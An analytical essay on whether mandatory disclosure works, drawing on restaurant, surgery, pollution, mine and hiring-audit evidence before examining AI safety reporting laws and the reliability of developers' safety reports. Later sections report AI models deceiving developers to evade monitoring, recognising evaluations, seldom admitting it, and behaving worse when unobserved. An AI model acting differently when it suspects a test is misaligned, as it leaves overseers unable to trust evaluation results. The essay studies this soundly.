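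The original study had also compared food-related admissions with admissions for other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, which clean kitchens should not affect. Ho and colleagues repeated that comparison using the rest of Southern California as the control area. After January 1998, food-related admissions fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the control area, while other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9% in both. The grades therefore had no detectable effect. The original study missed this partly because its model treated the two kinds of illness as following the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they moved in opposite directions there.

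In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie maintain that admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is insignificant. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties as well. This is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began before the grades did. The hospital data also can't show that the grades had no effect. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues found that better study designs would miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for so many of the cases.

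Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers responded still stands. But without the hospital result, it is much harder to rule out that lenient inspectors produced some of the higher scores. In *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, Makofske (2020) found good evidence of leniency in inspections from 2014 to 2016. For eleven types of violation, a Los Angeles inspector could deduct either two or four points, depending on severity. Restaurants on the edge of a better grade were 28% to 40% more likely to get the smaller deduction. This leniency probably raised the grade in 27% of the inspections where the choice of deduction could affect it.

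In 2017 the county tried to stop this by adding a three-point penalty for restaurants with more than one four-point violation. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction when the new penalty could change a restaurant's grade. The inspectors who did this most seem to have been stricter than their colleagues overall, so the most likely explanation is that they were reluctant to take away a restaurant's A over one judgement call. Charities bunch just above 90 in Charity Navigator's ratings for a similar reason, although charities prepare their own figures, while inspectors score restaurants.

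### Heart surgeons' death rates

A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating more safely or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people a year, of whom 90 have a 2% risk of dying and ten have a 12% risk. On average, three die. If the surgeon turns away the ten high-risk patients, the death rate falls from 3% to 2% with no change in skill, and those ten go without the operation or find another surgeon.

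New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, which should have removed surgeons' incentive to turn away the sickest. But the adjustment could use only what was in patients' records. If the records show only that two patients have diabetes, a surgeon who has examined both may know that one is far more likely to die.

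In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for such selection in national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared bypass patients, whom surgeons can accept or refuse, with heart attack patients, whom surgeons do not select because nearly everyone who survives the first minutes of a heart attack goes to hospital. If the report cards made surgeons more selective, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania should have become healthier relative to those in other states, while heart attack patients should not have.

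Bypass patients in the two states did become less ill relative to those in other states, by 3.7% to 5.3% as measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a group did not become less ill. More of them had bypasses after the report cards, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones. Among the sicker ones, the rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%.

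The death rate among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point over the same period. Several earlier studies looked only at those patients and concluded that the report cards saved lives. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result with their own data but attributed it to surgeons operating on healthier people. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

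Later reviews are more favourable to report cards. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that meta-analyses find mostly positive effects on patients' outcomes, and perhaps fewer deaths, but that results vary widely between the underlying studies. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, also found modest improvements in some outcomes, alongside avoidance of high-risk cases. Pooling studies does not correct for this avoidance if many of them counted only patients who had the operation. A fairer objection to Dranove and his co-authors, which they acknowledge, is that they covered at most the first four years. Weak surgeons may since have stopped operating, and others may have improved. One early benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals.

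*Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a case study of heart surgery in England, cites evidence that patients do not generally use published results to make decisions. Surgeons and hospitals probably responded to publication because they feared for their reputations, much as charities adjust their overhead for donors who seldom look it up.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987 American factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, plant by plant, as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no limits on the releases, but by the late 1990s reported releases of the chemicals on the original list had fallen by nearly half. Many writers on regulation treated the inventory as proof that disclosure works.

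Some of the decline was real, since companies installed equipment and changed their processes. But factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a new estimation method can lower the reported figure even if emissions stay the same. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, therefore compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported numbers also did not follow the pattern that genuine pollution measurements tend to follow, in which 1 is the most common and 9 the rarest. Invented or heavily rounded figures often depart from this pattern.

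The reporting threshold also made releases appear to fall more than they did. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount in a year, such as 25,000 pounds for a chemical it processes. A plant that processes 26,000 pounds and releases 2,000 must report those 2,000. If it processes 24,000 pounds the next year and releases 1,850, it doesn't have to report anything, and the public record shows a fall of 2,000 pounds when the true fall was 150. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear 2008) estimated that plants dropping below the threshold could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

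Other laws were also tightening over these years, and there was no obvious comparison group because every large factory in the country had to report. The inventory probably reduced pollution, but nobody can say by how much.

### Mine safety in financial reports

Federal inspectors cite American mines for safety violations, and the regulator's website lists the citations and injuries. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, mainly companies with publicly traded shares, to repeat much of this record in their financial reports. They also had to file a notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

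Anyone could already look up the mines' safety records, so the rule was close to an ideal test of whether it matters where people see information. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to file with mines whose owners did not. Both groups were visited by the same inspectors and listed on the same website. After the rule took effect, citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the covered mines, relative to the others. Labour productivity at the covered mines also fell. Working more safely often means working more slowly, so this makes it less likely that only the paperwork changed.

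Share prices and mutual funds' holdings also responded to safety news once it appeared in a financial filing. Investors apparently read these filings routinely, as Fung, Graham and Weil would have expected, but few had been checking the mine regulator's website.

The timing is the main reason for doubt. In April 2010, a few months before the law passed, an explosion at a listed company's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The comparison with other mines accounts for a general tightening of safety after the disaster, but not for extra pressure on large listed owners. Mines also report their own injuries, so some of that fall could be under-reporting, though citations, which inspectors write, fell by a similar amount.

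### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is the case closest to artificial intelligence. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates has had to commission a yearly independent bias audit, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. The audit reports impact ratios. If a tool advances 30 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

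Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. But an employer that posts nothing may be within the law, because the rule covers only tools that replace human judgement or count for more than other factors in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has judged its tool exempt or uses no tool at all.

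The city did little to check whether companies complied. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, reports that the city department responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision. Shen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with rules on AI training data, where a false statement may come to light only if a customer, vendor or data worker who knows it is false complains.

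We can therefore learn little from Law 144 about whether bias audits make hiring fairer, because too few employers published one. The law is much better evidence of what happens when organisations decide for themselves whether they have to disclose.

### Five conditions

The table compares these regimes with charity reporting on five conditions that might explain the results.

| Regime | Who measures? | Does the measure track the outcome? | Do users face a simple choice? | Can disclosers improve the score without improving? | Is silence punished? | Effect on conduct |
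|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Partly; no proven link to illness | Yes: eat here or walk on | Somewhat; inspectors round up near a cut-off | Yes, where posting is compulsory | Customers responded; cleaner kitchens likely but unproven |
| Surgeons' death rates | The state, from hospital records | Only for patients who have surgery | In theory; few patients use them | Yes, by declining sick patients | Yes | Harm to sicker patients at first; long run disputed |
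| Toxics Release Inventory | The factory, often by estimate | Partly; pounds are not toxicity | No for neighbours, easier for investors | Yes, by changing estimates or dropping below the threshold | Yes, but a small user need not report | Some real cuts, size unknown |
| Mine safety in financial reports | Inspectors for citations, mines for injuries | Closely | Yes for investors: hold or sell | With difficulty for citations | Yes | Fewer citations and injuries |
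| Hiring-algorithm audits | An auditor the employer hires | Partly; no pass mark | No; applicants need the job | Yes, by deciding the tool is exempt | Hardly ever | None shown |
| Charity overhead | The charity | No; costs are not results | Yes with star ratings, but few donors compare | Yes, by reallocating salaries | Yes for a missing return, rarely for a false one | Lower reported overhead, partly real |

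The differences between these cases are best explained by how easily people could raise their scores without improving their performance. Surgeons, factories and charities all had an easy way to do this, and at least some in each group used it. Mine owners had fewer opportunities, because they could not easily talk an inspector out of a citation or choose which tunnels to have inspected. A better rule can sometimes remove the opportunity. Dranove and his co-authors suggested publishing results for everyone with a given illness, such as all heart attack patients, because a hospital cannot improve those figures by refusing to operate.

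Independent measurement helps for the same reason, but it does not offer complete protection. The county's inspectors had no stake in any restaurant, but they skewed scores that would decide a grade. The Transparency Policy Project, which tracks such rules, describes research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among inspectors in New York.

Giving readers a simple choice matters mainly when they are members of the public. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages cut customers' intentions to buy from low scorers by 12%, relative to restaurants with higher scores. A warning shown only on the worst restaurants' pages cut those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get another. The mine rule worked without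 this simplification, but its readers were investors, who are used to dry tables and can sell their shares.

The penalty for silence is the hardest condition to judge. New York's hiring law suggests that it is necessary. The Los Angeles data seem to point the other way, since inspection scores rose by 3.9% even where posting the card was voluntary, compared with 5.3% where it was compulsory. Jin and Leslie warn against reading much into this, because restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected posting to become compulsory soon, as it did in most of them. Voluntary posting also raised revenue by less than compulsory posting did. Customers can treat a missing card as a bad sign only if they know the restaurant has one.

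These cases do not establish a general rule. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and six regimes can cover at most six of them. The conditions also come from cases whose results were already known, which makes them look more reliable than they are. "Success" also varies between rows. Fewer injuries in a mine are plainly good, while higher revenue for restaurants with an A shows only that customers noticed. Mining, the one regime with good evidence of safer conduct, had two advantages that are hard to separate: inspectors with a legal right to enter had already established the facts, and the people who read them could move money the same day.

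## What must AI developers now disclose, and to whom?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, which keeps those reports confidential. Under the European Union's rules, developers send a much fuller report to a regulator, and the public gets a summary at most. New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on California's that take effect in 2027 and 2028, and Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

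Developers published such documents before any law required them. The model card dates from 2018, and OpenAI published a longer system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Safety frameworks spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies each promised to publish one. Companies could be criticized for breaking this promise, but they could not be fined.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, opens with legislative findings that describe publishing a framework as "an industry best practice" but add that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The law therefore mostly requires leading developers to do what they were already doing. It should matter more for developers that published little, and for any tempted to stop publishing once their results become embarrassing.

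### California's SB 53

SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's computing threshold, and later fine-tuning counts towards that threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Frontier developers below that revenue line need only report basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They don't have to publish anything about its dangers, even if it is one of the most capable models in the world.

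Outsiders cannot easily observe how much computing power a developer used, and a developer that learns to build an equally capable model with less falls outside the law. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer will then apply, its use of outside assessors, and the dangers of models that only its own staff use. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

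A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not, but the law does not set the thresholds or a standard for the safeguards. The duty to comply goes further than pure disclosure, since a charity that reports 20% overhead has not promised to keep it there. It also gives developers a reason to promise little, because a promise to consider outside advice where appropriate is much harder to break than a promise to delay release until two outside teams have tested the safeguards. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

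Some information goes only to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Through these summaries, the office can learn of risks from a model before its public report, which is not due until the developer makes the model available to others.

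Californians cannot obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through a public records request. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymised, aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying them.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) only if the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. Loss of control over a model counts under similar conditions. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

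Developers may redact their public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Many of the false figures in charity returns came from carelessness or convenient guesses rather than deliberate lies. Carelessness might not count as reasonable, but an optimistic reading of an ambiguous test result could. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in that tier.

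### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Newsom described California's SB 53 as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions and disclosure duties. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026).

Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to revise it. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when developers know enough to reasonably believe that an incident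 has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to administer the law. Large developers pay for the office and must file a statement naming their owners and contacts. The office can fine them $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, and it publishes a list of the companies that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The list should help avoid a weakness of New York City's hiring law, under which an outsider who finds no bias audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt. If a well-known developer is missing from the state's list, a journalist can at least ask why.

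New York's final RAISE Act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that includes both. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

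The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file ownership statements from January 2027. From January 2028 they must publish frameworks and hire an auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the public documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also normally receives only the redacted copy.

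The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer substantially complied with the law. Because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, an audit could reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is any good, or repeat the developer's tests. Charity auditors were better at finding missing costs than misallocated ones. AI auditors may likewise be better at noticing a missing test than a result that the developer interpreted too generously.

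### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice or by other means, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers these models. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

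A developer that follows the chapter must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. It may redact only what national security laws require. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also include all test results relevant to those risks, any available reports by outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more.

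The office can compare these samples with the developer's conclusions. An official who reads that a model refused dangerous requests can look at what the model wrote. Researchers exposed false charity returns in a similar way, by finding a second record of the same facts. But an AI developer supplies both records, so the official still has to trust it to choose good tests and draw the samples at random.

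The office may also receive the full report after the model is in use. A developer that the office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version explaining why it decided to deploy the model.

The public sees much less. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Europeans can also read whatever developers publish to comply with California's SB 53, and may learn more from that than from what developers publish under EU law.

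The chapter's incident rules cover more than California's and mostly set shorter deadlines. A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

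The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

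A Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office had sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

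| Law | What the public sees | What only the government sees | Who checks the developer's statements? | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Nobody has to; the state must review incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, plus a list of large developers | Much the same as in California | Nobody has to; the state must review incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
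| Illinois, mostly from January 2028 | The same as in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same as in California | An independent auditor, every year | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Summaries, where necessary | Nearly unredacted Model Report; incident reports | The AI Office, if it chooses | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

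### Telling the public or telling a regulator

A developer may have to tell a regulator much more than it tells the public. Suppose a new model gives useful help with a step in making a dangerous virus in six of 50 trials. The developer adds a filter, and the number falls to one. In California, it has to publish a summary of the assessment and its results. It might write that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level and redact the numbers, arguing that public safety required it. The AI Office would receive both results, a description of the test and at least five of the transcripts. If only the developer's own staff used the model, California would not require a transparency report.

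There is a reason to keep parts of AI safety reports secret that doesn't apply to charity accounts. A detailed description of how a model helped with a virus might show someone how to repeat it. Developers may also tell a regulator things that they would not tell their competitors.

But confidential information is useful only if the regulator reads and acts on it. The IRS looked at very few charity returns and could not tell the public what it found, and journalists and academics did much of the work of exposing false returns. They cannot do the same for confidential incident reports.

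The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts behind the Code's safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100. Still, 36 people can read every report from 5 to 15 companies, a far better ratio than the IRS has for charities. They could also compare each public summary with the full report and object if the summary was misleading. This would combine the advantages of both systems, but the Code sets out what developers must do and does not oblige the AI Office to make the comparison.

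### Why start with transparency?

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and asked a group of experts for advice. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its report in June 2025. The report argued that good policy needs evidence and that developers hold much of that evidence privately. SB 53's findings follow the same reasoning, stating that access to what companies learn in their internal research would improve public trust, and that better evidence would let policymakers protect consumers while drawing on the industry's expertise. Legislators also wanted to keep up with a fast-moving technology without burdening smaller companies.

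This is a good argument for requiring disclosure before writing detailed safety standards, since a duty to publish test results can still apply when the tests change. It does less to justify leaving the results unchecked, because false evidence can lead to worse policy than no evidence. The working group itself saw a role for independent assessment.

Critics object that SB 53 has no systematic verification, and the text supports them. It does not require any state official to read a framework or a transparency report, or to test the model. The developer must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it can apparently comply by reporting that none were. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but only after finding out that it is false.

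The law addresses this problem mainly by protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee could expose a lie that no outside reader would detect, as the employee of Kids Wish Network tried to do before the charity fired her. But the new protection covers only employees who work on these risks, and others must rely on older laws. Whistleblowers also cannot report an error that no one at the company has noticed.

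Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that disclosure rules crowd out stronger ones. Illinois is modest evidence against this, because it added an audit requirement just over nine months after Newsom signed California's SB 53. But Illinois and California have different legislatures, and New York's had removed audits from its own bill.

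## Can a reader tell whether an AI safety report is accurate and complete?

A reader can sometimes tell that an AI safety report is incomplete, but can rarely tell whether its results are accurate. Developers choose their own tests and decide what the results mean, much as charities allocate their own costs. Models also increasingly identify situations as possible tests, so even an honestly obtained and reported result may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. On a strict count, developers also failed to announce 64% of the material changes to their safety frameworks. None of this evidence shows that a developer published a test result it knew to be false.

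### Choosing the test

Form 990 gives every charity the same three headings for its costs, but AI developers have no agreed standard for which tests to run, which tools and how many attempts to allow a model, or how to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

The number of attempts a developer allows can by itself reverse a test's conclusion. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt can report that the model usually fails. If the developer allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the model succeeds 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but the 89% figure matters more if an attacker could recognise the attempt that worked, and the 20% figure matters more if a failed attempt would be costly or attract attention.

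Published results leave similar room for choice. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a biology exercise from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had reached the company's second biology threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version defines this as functionally replacing the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In the exercise, 32 participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, and graders assessed their reports.

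That definition contains no number, so somebody has to decide which result counts. The table applies three invented rules to the published results.

| Invented rule for crossing the threshold | Published result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Graders give at least one report 5 out of 10 for feasibility | No report scored above 3 | No |
| Reproducing the work without the model would take more than 10 working days | Graders estimated 15 days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model | Yes |
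| Most participants say they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 said so | Yes |

The answer here depends on which rule is used, just as a charity's program ratio depends on which heading its director's salary is listed under. Some rules are better than others, because a plan that experts consider infeasible poses little threat, and participants may misjudge what they could have done alone. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have changed the decision.

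The participants' tools may have affected the scores too. Teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the product and its tools rather than to the model's abilities. With fewer of these problems, the same model might have helped them write better plans.

Sometimes the available tests are too easy to support a conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on its abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to establish one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on what Anthropic told it.

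### From the same scores to different answers

Developers also have to decide how to analyse the scores. One question in their safety reports is how much AI is speeding up their own research, since models that help to build better models might improve faster than the company's safety work. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying this, using Anthropic's own version of a public index of model capabilities.

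Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly three years of Anthropic's earlier progress in a single year. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

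METR published the whole range of estimates. A developer that published only its preferred estimate could fall on either side of a threshold, depending on which one it chose, without changing any scores. Mowshowitz cited METR's work in disputing Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. The wording of a framework can be just as open to interpretation, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI's own rules required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

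### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a charity's rent stays the same when an auditor checks it. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 for alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such a test.

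Anthropic tried to measure how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity looked for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without that estimate, a reader does not know how far to discount the other alignment results.

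Test results probably make models look better than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers altered a model's awareness of being tested. Covert harmful behaviour increased when they reduced that awareness and decreased when they strengthened it.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading an honest report could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of the developer's trials, the measured rate will be about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary conversations, the true rate in use will be about 9.6%, seven times as high. The real difference could be much smaller, or zero. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

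The obvious check, comparing cases in which the model suspected a test with cases in which it did not, is weak at 96% because only four cases in every hundred fall in the second group, and they may be unusual in other ways. Counting how often a model mentions its suspicion is not enough either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A reader who relied on the models' own statements would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, even though recognition had risen.

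Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need access to a model's internal workings, and that without it they may soon find it difficult to verify claims about loss of control. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

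Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This is a worse position than a charity's, because even an honest developer may not know how common evaluation awareness is, while an honest accountant with good time records can correct an overhead ratio.

### Changes that developers do not announce

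Safety frameworks are easier to check than test results because the text is public. A reader who keeps the old version can compare it with the new one. Zhu (2026) compared versions systematically in *Silent Revision* and measured how much of each revision developers had told readers about.

Twelve developers published a framework after the Seoul summit, and Zhu collected the public versions of each. The collection has 43 framework files and nine related documents. Some of the files are versions that a developer replaced without changing the version label. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these developers.

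A change counted as material if it altered the scope of a commitment, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, while renumbering a section is not. Zhu then read what the developer had published about the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and sorted the material changes into three groups.

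- Announced: the account shows that this commitment changed, and in which direction.
- Partly announced: the account mentions the commitment or its type, but not how it changed.
- Silent: the account does not mention it at all.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

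Microsoft's revision, for example, contained 21 material changes. The company announced three, partly announced five and did not mention 13. Its strict rate is (13 + 5)/21, or 86%, and its lenient rate is 13/21, or 62%.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
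| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no explanation of any revision. Zhu excluded them from the rates, so the headline figure omits the developer that explained least. Counting all of xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

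Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to about 48% of all changes.

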